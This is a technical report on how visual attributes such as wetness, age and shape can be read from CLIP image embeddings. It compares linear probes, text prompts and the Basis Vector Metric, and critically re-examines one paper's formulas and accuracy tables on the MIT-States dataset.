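# Reading visual attributes such as wetness, age or shape from CLIP image embeddings

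## What a CLIP image embedding is and how an attribute is read from it

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the text belongs to the image. The list for an image is its image embedding, which has 768 entries in the ViT-L/14 version.

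Most people use CLIP embeddings to identify the object in a photograph, and the embeddings work well for this. Researchers have also asked whether an embedding's 768 numbers encode attributes such as the wetness of a dog, the age of a face or the curve of a road. No single number is labelled "wetness", so reading an attribute requires a rule for computing it from all of them, and different rules can give different answers for the same photograph.

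### Training and the two encoders

To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so it included common adjectives as well as nouns.

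Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. The image encoder, in ViT-L/14 a Vision Transformer that cuts the picture into small square patches, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) reduces this to 768, and a last step scales the result to length 1. The text encoder, also a Transformer, takes its vector from the position that marks the end of the text, then projects and scales it in the same way. The training loss compares every image in the batch with every text. For image i it is

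loss_i = −log [ exp(x_i·y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j / τ) ]

where x_i is the embedding of the image, y_i that of its own text, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. A matching loss swaps the roles of image and text, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. It ended at 1/100, according to Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. At that value a lead of 0.05 in x·y multiplies the odds of a match by e^5, or about 148.

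This loss does not refer to attributes. It falls when an image matches its own caption better than the other 32,767 in the batch. A batch with a photograph of a wet dog will seldom contain a caption about a dry dog in an otherwise identical scene, so recognizing the dog is usually enough to pick the right caption. Some researchers therefore blame CLIP's weaknesses on a task that is too easy, and add deliberately confusing captions to each batch. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) mention that view in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* but mainly blame what the captions contain.

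### What captions leave out

People who write captions leave out what a reader would take for granted. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a caption that described a Vespa scooter as yellow, while a caption for a bunch of bananas did not mention the colour, because bananas are usually yellow. Kamath and colleagues trace such omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (1975), under which a speaker gives as much information as the occasion requires and no more. A caption nearly always has to name the object, but it seldom has to mention that the object is dry, whole or new, because readers expect that.

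Video captions also contain more nouns than adjectives. *LocoMotion* (2024) reports averages of 6.9 nouns and 1.8 adjectives per caption in WebVid, which uses alt-text as captions, and 4.3 nouns and 0.7 adjectives in VATEX, whose captions people wrote by hand. Because these captions describe videos, they are only a rough guide to the text CLIP was trained on.

Attribute words are common in captions overall. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) counted the words from a list of objects and a list of attributes in LAION-2B, a public collection of image–text pairs used to train open replications of CLIP, and found that the attribute words occurred more often. Kamath and colleagues found that "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. In Schrodi and colleagues' account, the probability of a word given the image matters, rather than its overall frequency. A photograph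 of a dog very probably has "dog" in its caption, whereas a photograph with something black in it may well have a caption without "black". The image encoder does not see the caption, so it does best in training when its embedding mostly represents what captions usually name.

They tested this on synthetic data, so they could control both the images and the captions. The images were handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and the captions were strings of words for those factors. They trained five CLIP models, each on captions that always named one chosen factor and only sometimes the others. Each model's embeddings then grouped images mainly by the factor that its captions always named. In another run, they always named the digit and changed only how many attributes the captions listed. The bias towards the digit shrank as the captions listed more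 attributes, although the images stayed the same. This controlled experiment is strong evidence that the bias comes from the captions, and not from a digit being inherently easier to encode than its colour.

Schrodi and colleagues measured the bias by calculating how much more similar two images are, on average, when they share an object than when they do not, then subtracting the same difference for attributes. Most of the 98 CLIP-like models they examined were biased towards objects. However, the size of the bias did not predict how well a model recognised attributes, and models that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at recognising attributes too. An embedding can place objects far apart and attributes close together and still keep the attributes distinct, though whether they can be recovered depends on the readout.

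### Attributes, states and families

*Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) defines a visual attribute as a property of an object that can be measured visually and has a meaning in words, such as the shape of a hat or the colour of a ball. Here, an attribute is a property that an adjective names, as opposed to the object that has it.

A state is an attribute that an object can gain or lose, such as melted or sliced. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the object's physical and functional condition, as far as an image shows it. Isola, Lim and Adelson introduced an older source of examples, the MIT-States photograph collection, in *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections* (2015). They chose 115 adjectives for physical transformations and paired them with opposites where clear ones existed, such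 as raw and cooked. They assumed that a state looks similar across objects. For example, chocolate, sugar and butter are all smooth, goopy and dripping when melted.

That assumption holds better for some adjectives than for others, so it helps to sort them into attribute families, groups of related attributes such as wetness, age, shape, surface finish or size. In *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021) labelled 620 attributes across families that include colour, material, shape, size, texture and action, and found that different families require looking at different parts of the image. The object's own area is often enough for colour or material, but "bald-headed" requires looking at one part of a person, and telling jumping from crouching may require the surroundings. Kamath and colleagues expect CLIP to learn colour well despite the gaps in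 captions, because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. An old shoe and an old bridge have much less in common. What counts as large or small also depends on the kind of object, since a large dog is smaller than a small house.

### One formula for the readouts

The methods for reading an attribute differ less than their names suggest. Nearly all of them compute

score = w·z + b

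where z is the image embedding, w is a vector of the same length, w·z is their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and b is a fixed number. A higher score counts in favour of the attribute. With several candidate labels, each label has its own w and b, and the highest score wins. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use this form for trained classifiers and text prompts alike, and treat a prompt as a probe whose weights come from the text encoder. The methods part ways over the origin of w.

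| Method | Where w comes from | b |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | training on images with attribute labels | learned |
| Text matching | the text embedding of a prompt, such as "a photo of a wet dog" | 0 |
| Image matching | the embedding of a labelled example image, or the average of several | 0 |
| Basis vectors | one vector per attribute, averaged from examples or trained | usually 0 |

A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains only w and b. It is usually a logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and adjusts w and b to give the labelled images high probabilities for their true labels. Isola and colleagues trained one such classifier per adjective on the features of an older image network. They tested each classifier only on a noun left out of its training, so a classifier for "sliced" would be tested on apples after training on images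 that included no apples.

Text matching needs no labelled images. The user writes one prompt per label and picks the label whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues observe that this is a logistic regression classifier with unit-length inputs, unit-length weights and no bias b. The text encoder computes the weights from the prompts, so changing the wording changes w. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5.

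A text prompt rarely supplies the best available w. Across 27 datasets, Radford and colleagues found that trained probes mostly beat text matching by 10 to 25 points. Text matching came within 3 points on only five datasets. Part of the probes' lead may come from their input. For the Vision Transformer models, the probes were fitted to the vector before the projection, which in ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers instead of 768. If P is the projection matrix and z′ is the earlier vector, then w·(Pz′) = (Pᵀw)·z′. Any linear score on the projected vector can therefore be computed as a linear score on the earlier one, but some linear scores on the earlier vector can't be computed from the projected one.

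The simplest form of image matching gives an image the label of its most similar example. Each example's score is linear in the image's embedding, but choosing the largest score lets the boundary between "wet" and "dry" bend around individual examples. Replacing the examples with one average per label makes the boundary straight. Basis vectors are a small set of vectors, each representing an attribute or concept. *Basis Vector Metric* (BVM; Oprea and Powers, 2023) starts with the average embedding for each adjective as its basis vectors, then adjusts them through training.

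With only two labels, the rule assigns "wet" if (w_wet − w_dry)·z + (b_wet − b_dry) is above zero. Anything the two vectors share cancels in the subtraction, which helps text matching because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the common space. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the two centres, on a sphere of radius 1. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over its cause, and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reviews studies in which narrowing the gap did not always improve results.

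### Dot product and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(w, z) = w·z / (|w| |z|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. (Oprea and Powers print the same formula but wrongly describe 0 as identical and 1 as different.) For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, and ranking by highest similarity gives the same order as ranking by smallest distance, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cos). CLIP's training and its standard text matching use only unit-length vectors, so the choice of measure makes no difference there.

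The choice between dot product and cosine matters when the vectors' lengths vary. Suppose an image is at z = (1, 2), a "wet" vector is at (0, 1) and a "dry" vector is at (6, −1). The dot products are 2 for wet and 4 for dry, so dry scores higher, but the cosines are 0.89 for wet and 0.29 for dry. The dry vector has the larger dot product because it is long, although it points well away from the image. Dividing by |z| alone would not change which label scores higher, since both are compared with the same image. It could change the order when many images are sorted by their score for one label.

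Averaging produces vectors of unequal length even when every embedding starts at length 1, because the more the members of a group differ, the shorter their average. An adjective that applies to many kinds of object can thus end up with a shorter vector w than one that applies to few. A shorter w tends to give a lower score under the dot product, because CLIP's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone where the products are positive. Among 5,000 images, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between outputs of CLIP's Vision Transformer, and a minimum of 0.05. The crowding also makes a single similarity value hard to interpret, since 0.47 is the average for two arbitrary images.

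### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two entries, the first for the object and the second for the attribute, with four photographs at these points:

- wet dog (5, 1)
- dry dog (5, −1)
- wet road (−5, 1)
- dry road (−5, −1)

The object coordinate is five times as large as the attribute coordinate, in keeping with the bias towards objects. Each method now classifies the held-out wet dog as wet or dry, using only the other three photographs or the text prompts. In this example, the "wet" prompt lies at (−0.6, 0.8) and the "dry" prompt at (0, −1), so both have length 1. The "wet" prompt points partly towards roads, as it might if the word appeared mostly in captions of rainy streets.

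| Readout | Score for "wet" | Score for "dry" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar example, by cosine | −0.92 (wet road) | 0.92 (dry dog) | dry |
| Average per label, by cosine | −0.92 | −0.20 | dry |
| Text prompt, by cosine | −0.43 | −0.20 | dry |
| Linear probe, w = (0, 1), b = 0 | 1 | −1 | wet |

Image matching fails because the other dog is by far the closest photograph. Radford and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a model's own embeddings to find duplicate images: different soccer balls, or different flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity. Averaging the examples for each label does not help here, since the only wet example left is a road. Adding a second wet dog at (5, 1) moves the wet average to (0, 1), where the object coordinates cancel out and the answer becomes correct. Averaging works when the examples for each label cover a similar mix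 of objects.

The text prompts fail because their difference, (−0.6, 1.8), points mostly along the attribute axis but also slightly along the object axis. For a wet dog, the object coordinate of 5 contributes −3 to the score, which outweighs the +1.8 from the attribute. Every dog is therefore classified as dry and every road as wet.

The probe can learn w = (0, 1) from the three remaining photographs. Of all lines that separate the one wet photograph from the two dry ones, the horizontal axis leaves the widest margin, and it puts the wet dog on the correct side. Logistic regression could still go wrong, because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. A very heavy penalty pushes w towards the difference between the label averages, (−5, 2), which again mostly separates dogs from roads. Radford and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each dataset, from a range between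 10^−6 and 10^6.

Each of the four points is exactly the sum of an object vector and an attribute vector, a structure called linear factorization. Uselis and colleagues find that real CLIP embeddings have this structure only partly, with the vectors for different concepts nearly at right angles. The example therefore shows how methods can disagree about the same embedding, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do in practice. It also doesn't settle what a successful probe proves about the encoder.

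### Measures

Accuracy is the share of images that receive the right label. Guessing among k equally common labels gives an accuracy of 1/k, which is called chance. Newman and colleagues use ten prompts per image, so chance is 10%. The plane above has two labels, so chance is 50%, and the text prompts only match it, labelling two of the four photographs correctly. If we instead hold out each photograph in turn and give it the label of the most similar remaining photograph, all four labels are wrong. Accuracy this far below chance is a sign that the method is responding to something other than the attribute, in this case the object.

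Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 115 adjectives are equally frequent and the task is to tell "wet" from all the rest, a classifier that always answers "not wet" is right 99.1% of the time. Its recall for "wet", the share of truly wet images that it labels wet, is zero. Recall is also misleading on its own, because a method that labels every image wet scores 100%.

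Graded attributes such as age call for a measure of order. Spearman rank correlation replaces the true values and the scores by their ranks and compares the two. Without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. If a method orders five faces from youngest to oldest but swaps the two oldest, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1, a fully reversed one −1, and scores unrelated to age give values near 0. Because only the order counts, ρ can be 1 even when the scores would be useless for stating anyone's age in years.

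## Telling the states of one object apart: the Basis Vector Metric test

Most of the readouts in the two-dimensional example failed because a dog lies closer to other dogs than to anything wet. That obstacle largely disappears when every photograph shows the same kind of object. Oprea and Powers tested this easier case in a manuscript dated August 2023 and posted online in September 2025. They took one noun at a time, such as apple, and compared seven methods of telling its states apart (peeled, pureed and so on) from CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. Their own method, the Basis Vector Metric (BVM), had the highest average accuracy at 66.14%, less than a percentage point ahead of Naive Bayes, a much older method.

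### The photographs

The photographs come from MIT-States, which Isola and colleagues built from web searches. Besides their 115 adjectives, they chose 249 nouns for objects, materials and scenes. Most of the 28,635 possible combinations make no sense, so they used the frequency of phrases on the web to find plausible ones. For each adjective A and noun N they computed the pointwise mutual information

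PMI(A, N) = log [ P(A, N) / (P(A) P(N)) ]

where P(A, N) is the probability of the two-word phrase. The value is above zero when the phrase is more common than the frequencies of its two words would suggest. If the adjective had an opposite, the lower of the two values counted, so both "ripe" and "unripe" had to go with the noun. They took the 20 best adjectives for each noun and dropped those that scored below the average of the 20, which left about nine per noun.

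They then searched Bing for 2,550 phrases, saved up to 50 images for each, and had crowd workers remove images that did not show the noun. Nobody checked the adjective at this stage, so a photograph of a banana was labeled ripe if Bing returned it for "ripe banana". Human raters in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) picked the listed adjective only 31.79% of the time. The released collection has 53,753 images, 245 nouns and 1,962 adjective-noun pairs, according to *Graph-guided Cross-composition Feature Disentanglement for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2024), or about 27 images per pair.

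Oprea and Powers dropped every pair with 20 images or fewer. They trained on the first 20 images of each remaining pair and tested on the rest, leaving about a dozen test images per state for many nouns.

Keeping the object fixed removes one source of confusion, but photographs of different states can still differ in other ways. Photographs of sliced apples probably show more knives and cutting boards than photographs of ripe apples do, so a classifier can score well by recognising the board. High accuracy on this test means that photographs with different labels have different embeddings, but the difference may come from something other than the state.

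### How BVM works

BVM learns one vector per state from the embeddings of a frozen CLIP model. Suppose a noun has k states, with N = 20 training images for each, and every embedding has d = 768 numbers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Stack the training embeddings into a matrix D with kN rows and d columns.
2. Build a target matrix T with kN rows and k columns. Each row has a 1 in the column for that image's state and 0 everywhere else.
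3. Average the training embeddings of each state. The k averages are the starting rows of the basis matrix B.
4. Scale each row of B to length 1 and compute D·Bᵀ, which holds the dot product of every training image with every basis vector.
5. Adjust B slightly to bring D·Bᵀ closer to T. This uses Adam, a standard optimiser that sets a separate step size for each number. Repeat steps 4 and 5, in this experiment 1,000 times.
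6. For a new image with embedding Q, compute M = Q·Bᵀ·Tᵀ and pick the state with the highest score.

The paper gives B the size N × d, which cannot be right. B would then have 20 basis vectors for every noun, so D·Bᵀ would have 20 columns. Subtracting T from it would only work for a noun with exactly 20 states, and no noun has that many. B must have k rows, which also fits the paper's description of one average per adjective.

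The final multiplication by Tᵀ is unnecessary. Q·Bᵀ already gives k scores, one per state. Multiplying by Tᵀ repeats each score 20 times, once for every training image of that state, to give kN entries. The highest score stays the same, so the answer is the state whose basis vector has the highest dot product with Q.

The printed loss is a more serious problem:

loss = (1/N) Σ (D·Bᵀ − T)

The stated aim is to bring this to zero. But the formula adds up signed errors, so a score that is too high cancels one that is too low. If an image has the target (1, 0) and gets the scores (0, 1), the errors are −1 and +1, and the loss is zero even though the answer is wrong. An optimiser that minimised this loss would not stop at zero either. Apart from the factor 1/N, the loss equals

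(Σ z_i)·(Σ b_j) − kN

where the z_i are the training embeddings and the b_j the basis vectors. With every b_j at length 1, this is lowest when they all point directly away from the average image. The basis vectors would then be identical, and BVM could not tell any states apart. Its actual accuracy rules that out, so the code must have minimised something else, probably the squares or absolute values of the errors. With squares, BVM is ordinary least-squares regression onto targets of 0 and 1, except that each weight vector has length 1.

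A two-dimensional example shows the effect of such training. Ripe bananas lie 18° above the horizontal axis and unripe ones 18° below it, all at distance 1 from the origin. The horizontal coordinate represents what the photographs have in common, and the vertical one represents ripeness. The "ripe" basis vector starts at 18°, where it gives ripe bananas their target score of 1 but gives unripe ones 0.81 instead of 0. Turning the vector to about 61°, so that it points mostly along the ripeness axis, lowers the two scores to 0.73 and 0.19 and reduces the squared error from 0.65 to 0.11.

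However, none of the labels change, because the "unripe" vector turns just as far in the opposite direction and the boundary between the two states stays on the horizontal axis. Training can improve accuracy only where the averages put the boundary in the wrong place, for instance because a few unusual photographs shifted one of the averages.

### A linear classifier under another name

BVM's score for state j is b_j·z, which is the general readout formula with w = b_j and the constant b set to zero. BVM scores state i higher than state j whenever (b_i − b_j)·z is above zero, so the boundary between any two states is flat and passes through the origin. This would still be true if BVM added up the scores of several basis vectors for each state, because b₁·z + b₂·z = (b₁ + b₂)·z.

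Logistic regression also draws flat boundaries, but unlike BVM, it is trained to give the true label a high probability, and it can learn a bias and weight vectors of any length. BVM can partly make up for its missing bias because CLIP embeddings cluster around a common direction m. This makes m·z nearly the same value c for every image, so adding (β/c)·m to a weight vector raises its score by about β, as a bias would. The fixed length limits this adjustment, since a vector of length 1 that points more towards m has smaller components along the directions in which the states differ.

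Bathroom has the most states of any noun, 13, so no noun has more than 260 training images, while each embedding has 768 entries. With so few images, a linear classifier with unconstrained weights can nearly always label them all correctly, even if the labels have been shuffled. Many different boundaries do this, and they may classify new photographs differently. The loss, the constraint on length and the amount of training determine which boundary a method finds, so BVM could do better or worse than logistic regression on the test images. Oprea and Powers did not run logistic regression in this experiment, although it is the method most similar to BVM. They used it only in their test across all nouns, where it beat BVM on average.

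The BVM paper cites *Equiangular Basis Vectors* (Shen, Sun and Wei, 2023) for the concept behind BVM. That paper developed a method for training image networks. Before training on any images, the method gives each class a fixed vector of length 1, chosen so that the cosine between any two vectors is close to zero. The assignment is arbitrary, so the vector for "dog" has nothing to do with dogs at first. Training then changes the image network until its embeddings of dog photographs are close to that vector. BVM instead keeps CLIP's image embeddings fixed and adjusts the vectors.

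On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Shen and colleagues obtained 78.14% accuracy with their fixed vectors and 77.71% with an ordinary trained final layer, using the same network and settings. Shortening the vectors from 1,000 numbers to 100 lowered accuracy by about two points. These results come from training an encoder, so they give no reason to expect that BVM will read states well from a frozen one.

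### The averages

Oprea and Powers report these averages over the nouns:

| Method | Basis for choosing a state | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BVM | dot product with a trained vector | 66.14% |
| Naive Bayes | probability of each entry, given the state | 65.23% |
| Cosine similarity | angle to the training data | 55.99% |
| Binary index | number of differing bits | 52.17% |
| Dot product | dot product with the training data | 45.43% |
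| Product quantization | number of differing codes | 41.95% |
| Small neural network | two trained layers | 22.99% |

Naive Bayes treats the 768 entries as independent once the state is known, and multiplies their probabilities. The usual version for continuous numbers fits a bell curve to each entry for each state, using the mean and spread of the training examples. If Oprea and Powers used that version, their naive Bayes classifier uses the same averages as BVM, plus the spread, and needs no repeated adjustment.

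The binary index and product quantization exist mainly to save memory and time in large searches. For the binary index, Oprea and Powers scaled each entry to a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits, then counted the bits in which two vectors differ. This measures distance only roughly, because neighbouring numbers can have very different codes. For example, 127 and 128 are coded as 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every bit. It is therefore surprising that the binary index scored within four points of cosine similarity. Product quantization replaces each stretch of the vector with the code of a similar stretch from a fixed list. Counting mismatched codes ignores how similar the stretches they represent are, which may explain product quantization's lower score.

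BVM's lead over naive Bayes is small. BVM scores higher on 113 nouns and naive Bayes on 96, and they tie on the other 36. If coin flips decided the 209 untied nouns, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. Each method leads by a wide margin on some nouns. BVM scores 80% on "ball" to naive Bayes's 54.29%, but 38.81% on "wax" to naive Bayes's 50.75%. Oprea and Powers suggest that training for more than 1,000 rounds could widen BVM's lead. More training could also shrink the lead, because with 20 photographs per state, BVM may fit accidental features of those photographs.

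### Chance levels and two kinds of average

The small neural network reduces the 768 numbers to five and then computes one score per state. For about nine nouns in ten, its accuracy is exactly 1/k, where k is the noun's number of states (12.5% for eight states, for example). A network that gave the same answer for every photograph would have this accuracy, so the training apparently failed, and the network's average accuracy is not evidence about CLIP. The paper does not list how many states each noun has, but readers can infer the number from the network's accuracy.

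The meaning of a score depends heavily on the number of states. BVM gets 35.27% on bathroom, which has 13 states, and 86.84% on deck, which has two. The bathroom score is 4.6 times the accuracy of random guessing, while the deck score is only 1.7 times.

Six nouns (armor, column, drum, flame, table and vacuum) score 100% under every method, including the failed network. They appear to have only one state left after small groups were removed, so no method could give a wrong answer. If the published averages count every noun equally, leaving out these six lowers BVM to about 65.3% and cosine similarity to about 54.9% but doesn't change the ranking.

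The table seems to combine two different accuracy measures, which is a problem for comparing BVM with the similarity measures. A constant answer scores exactly 1/k only if accuracy is computed separately for each state and then averaged over the states. The scores for naive Bayes and BVM instead fit the plain share of correct photographs. On blade, their 49.44% and 42.70% equal 44 and 38 out of 89, while none of the other methods' scores corresponds to a whole number out of 89.

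The scores for palm fit a test set with 25 photographs of one state and a single photograph of the other. Always choosing the more common state would score 50% if the states count equally and 96.15% if the photographs do. The paper lists 50% for cosine similarity and 96.15% for BVM, so the two methods may have given identical answers. The scores for bush fit 13 photographs of one state and five of the other. Always choosing the more common state would be right for 72% of those photographs, while BVM was right for 66.67%.

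The two measures nearly agree when a noun's states have similar numbers of test images. The comparison between BVM and naive Bayes is also reliable because both use the plain share. BVM's ten-point lead over cosine similarity is much less certain, and measuring how much of it is real would require the individual predictions.

### Why the dot product trails cosine similarity

Cosine similarity and the dot product appear to be scored on the same measure, so the gap of more than ten points between them needs another explanation. The two methods would have given the same answers if all the vectors had length 1. Either Oprea and Powers did not scale the embeddings to length 1, or they compared the test images with averages of embeddings, which vary in length even when each embedding has length 1.

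One example in the paper suggests that the cosine method compared each image with averages of training images rather than with single ones. It labelled a training photograph of a sharp blade as "narrow". In a search through single training images, the photograph's closest match would have been itself, with a cosine of 1, and the label would have been "sharp" (unless the same picture also appears under "narrow blade"). A vote among several neighbours could also produce the error. If the method did use averages, it is the same as BVM before training, and the difference between their scores would measure what training adds, once both are scored with the same measure of accuracy.

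*Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022), a study of memory models that retrieve stored images, notes that an image can have a higher dot product with a different image than with itself if the other image's vector is longer. On raw colour photographs, the dot product mostly reflected how high the pixel values were. The noun-by-noun scores suggest that vector length has a similar effect with CLIP embeddings. On balloon, bear, tiger and snow, the dot product scores exactly 1/k, as it would if the longest vector always gave the highest dot product.

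*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) tests how vector length affects object recognition with the smaller CLIP model ViT-B/32. The task had 20 classes with five example images each. After training with cosine similarity, accuracy was 59.30% under cosine and 53.72% under the dot product. Scaling only the stored class vectors to length 1 brought dot-product accuracy up to 59.30%. Scaling only the test image's vector left it at 53.72%, as the formula predicts.

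The dot product is not worse than cosine in general. When each model in that study used the same measure in training and testing, the dot product averaged 71.64% across the CLIP configurations and cosine 69.02%. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) recommends checking which measure the training used. CLIP's training compares only unit-length embeddings, so cosine is the natural choice.

### Elephant, blade and candy

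This table shows how much the ranking of the methods varies across three nouns. The numbers of states and test images are inferred from the scores that Oprea and Powers report.

| | Elephant | Blade | Candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Test images | 101 | 89 | 47 |
| Random guessing | 14.29% | 12.50% | 25.00% |
| BVM | 31.68% | 42.70% | 87.23% |
| Naive Bayes | 22.77% | 49.44% | 78.72% |
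| Cosine similarity | 30.79% | 33.50% | 62.93% |
| Binary index | 44.88% | 35.57% | 41.92% |
| Dot product | 31.77% | 30.72% | 34.60% |
| Product quantization | 32.28% | 20.31% | 45.73% |

On blade, naive Bayes classifies six more photographs correctly than BVM. The paper shows two training photographs labelled "sharp", for which the four similarity measures chose "narrow", naive Bayes "bent", BVM "wide" and the neural network "curved". All seven answers count as wrong, but a blade can be sharp, narrow and curved at once, and the label records only the phrase someone typed into Bing. BVM's errors on these training photographs suggest that its fixed lengths or its loss kept it from fitting data that an unconstrained linear classifier could nearly always fit.

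Isola and colleagues knew that one photograph can show several states, but for simplicity they assumed a single dominant one. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2021) illustrates the consequence with a photograph of a cat that shows the animal's size, surface texture and age but is labelled only with the texture. A method that correctly gives the cat's age is still marked wrong. The more kinds of attribute a noun's labels cover, the lower the score that even a perfect method could reach.

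This may partly explain why the methods do poorly on elephants. Isola and colleagues show old and young elephants among their examples, and an old elephant is usually also large and wrinkled. Naive Bayes labels only 23 of the 101 photographs correctly, and BVM labels 32. The binary index scores highest, at 44.88%, but that figure is hard to interpret because it gives every state equal weight. If one of the seven states had only two test images, a single photograph would change the score by about seven points.

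Candy is the clearest success for BVM, with 41 of 47 photographs correct against 37 for naive Bayes. Candy has only four states, fewer than the other two nouns, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. The kind of state evidently matters too, because BVM reaches only 48.28% on tiger, which also has four. But a noun's score pools all its adjectives, so it doesn't show which ones the embeddings separate well.

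## Telling 115 adjectives apart across all objects

The single-noun test involved distinguishing a few states of one kind of object. Oprea and Powers then pooled the photographs by adjective, so that one class held every wet object in MIT-States and another held every old one, and tested how well each method distinguished an adjective from all the others. They shuffled the images of each adjective, trained on 80% and tested on the other 20%. This time they compared BVM only with logistic regression. On CLIP embeddings, logistic regression averaged 45.13%, and BVM, after 5,000 rounds of training, averaged 40.46%.

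Results for individual adjectives vary much more than these averages. Logistic regression recognises 67% of the mossy things and 19% of the damp ones. BVM recognises 77% of the ruffled things and none of the shiny ones. Part of this variation comes from the method, the labels and the choice of objects, so a low score does not necessarily mean that CLIP encodes the adjective badly.

### What the percentages measure

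Oprea and Powers describe the task as one adjective against the rest, with the chosen adjective as class 0 and all the others as class 1. A method that always predicted "no" would be about 99% accurate, so their scores must be recall. The printed examples support this and also show that each method's final output was one adjective from the full list. For one photograph labelled "melted", both methods predicted "molten". Guessing at random among 115 adjectives gives a recall of 0.9%, so 45% is about fifty times chance.

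BVM finds 85% of the engraved objects and logistic regression finds 65%. These recall figures do not measure false alarms, and the paper does not report how many unengraved objects each method called engraved.

The paper does not give the number of test images per adjective either, but readers can work out most of them from the percentages. For "wet", logistic regression scores 30.77% and BVM 16.35%. The smallest number of images that gives both percentages is 104, with 32 correct for logistic regression and 17 for BVM. For "young", the smallest number is 46, with 24 and 33 correct. The true number could be a multiple of the smallest one, but that is unlikely when the smallest is already large.

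With these counts, the 95% margin of error for "wet" is about 9 percentage points for logistic regression and 7 for BVM. For "young", the margins are about 14 and 13 points. If both methods were tested on the same images, the comparison also depends on how many correct answers they share. For "wet", a lead of 15 photographs is hard to attribute to chance even if they share none. For "young", BVM's lead of nine photographs would be strong evidence if BVM was also right on every photograph that logistic regression got right, but weak evidence if the two mostly succeeded on different photographs.

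The published averages, 45.13% for logistic regression and 40.46% for BVM, are almost certainly the share of all test photographs that each method got right. The plain means of the 115 rows are lower, at 42.4% and 32.2%. For the 88 adjectives from "curved" onwards whose counts can be worked out, weighting each adjective by its number of photographs gives 45.0% and 39.8%, close to the published figures. Counting every adjective equally doubles logistic regression's lead, from about 5 points to 10. Logistic regression scores higher on 81 adjectives and BVM on 28, and they tie on six.

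For the first 24 adjectives alphabetically in the table, from "ancient" to "crushed", the two columns do not fit the same number of test images in any row that can be checked. Oprea and Powers may have scored the two methods on different sets of photographs there, so comparisons between the methods are less reliable for those rows.

They also repeated the test with VGG19, an older image network trained to name objects, and got 4.66% for logistic regression and 4.71% for BVM. The difference of 0.05 points is about five photographs out of some 10,750, which is weak evidence for their suggestion that BVM could win with the right encoder. Both scores are also suspiciously low. Always answering "small", apparently the most common adjective, would score about 3%, and Isola and colleagues reached 11.72% with features from another older network, in a test that should have been harder. A mistake in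 extracting or scaling the VGG19 features is a more likely explanation than the network's features containing almost no information about attributes.

### Nine families of adjectives

Oprea and Powers list the adjectives alphabetically in their table. This report groups some of them into the families below and counts every adjective in a family equally. Many adjectives, such as "pierced" and "tight", belong to no family.

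| Family | Adjectives | Logistic regression | BVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and weathering | mossy, rusty, moldy, eroded, weathered | 55% | 65% |
| Age | ancient, old, new, young, modern | 52% | 60% |
| Shape | bent, curved, straight, coiled, winding | 48% | 37% |
| Food preparation | raw, cooked, browned, caramelized, peeled, sliced, diced, mashed, pureed, whipped | 42% | 41% |
| Breakage | broken, cracked, chipped, dented, shattered, splintered | 40% | 19% |
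| Size | huge, large, small, tiny | 37% | 33% |
| Creases | creased, crinkled, crumpled, wrinkled | 34% | 17% |
| Wetness | wet, damp, dry | 33% | 18% |
| Surface finish | shiny, dull, smooth, rough | 21% | 7% |

Age scores far higher than surface finish under both methods, and no plausible regrouping of the adjectives would reverse that. Smaller gaps depend on which adjectives each family includes. Adding "muddy" to the wetness family raises its logistic regression score from 33% to 39%, above the score for size. Leaving out the adjectives from the doubtful first 24 rows gives 51% and 58% for age, and 45.5% and 30% for shape.

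The family averages also combine very different scores. Logistic regression finds 67% of coiled things and 64% of straight ones, but only 35% to 38% of bent, curved and winding ones. In the wetness family, it finds 48% of dry things, 31% of wet things and 19% of damp things. CLIP therefore reads shape better than wetness for only some pairs of adjectives. For example, "dry" scores higher than "curved".

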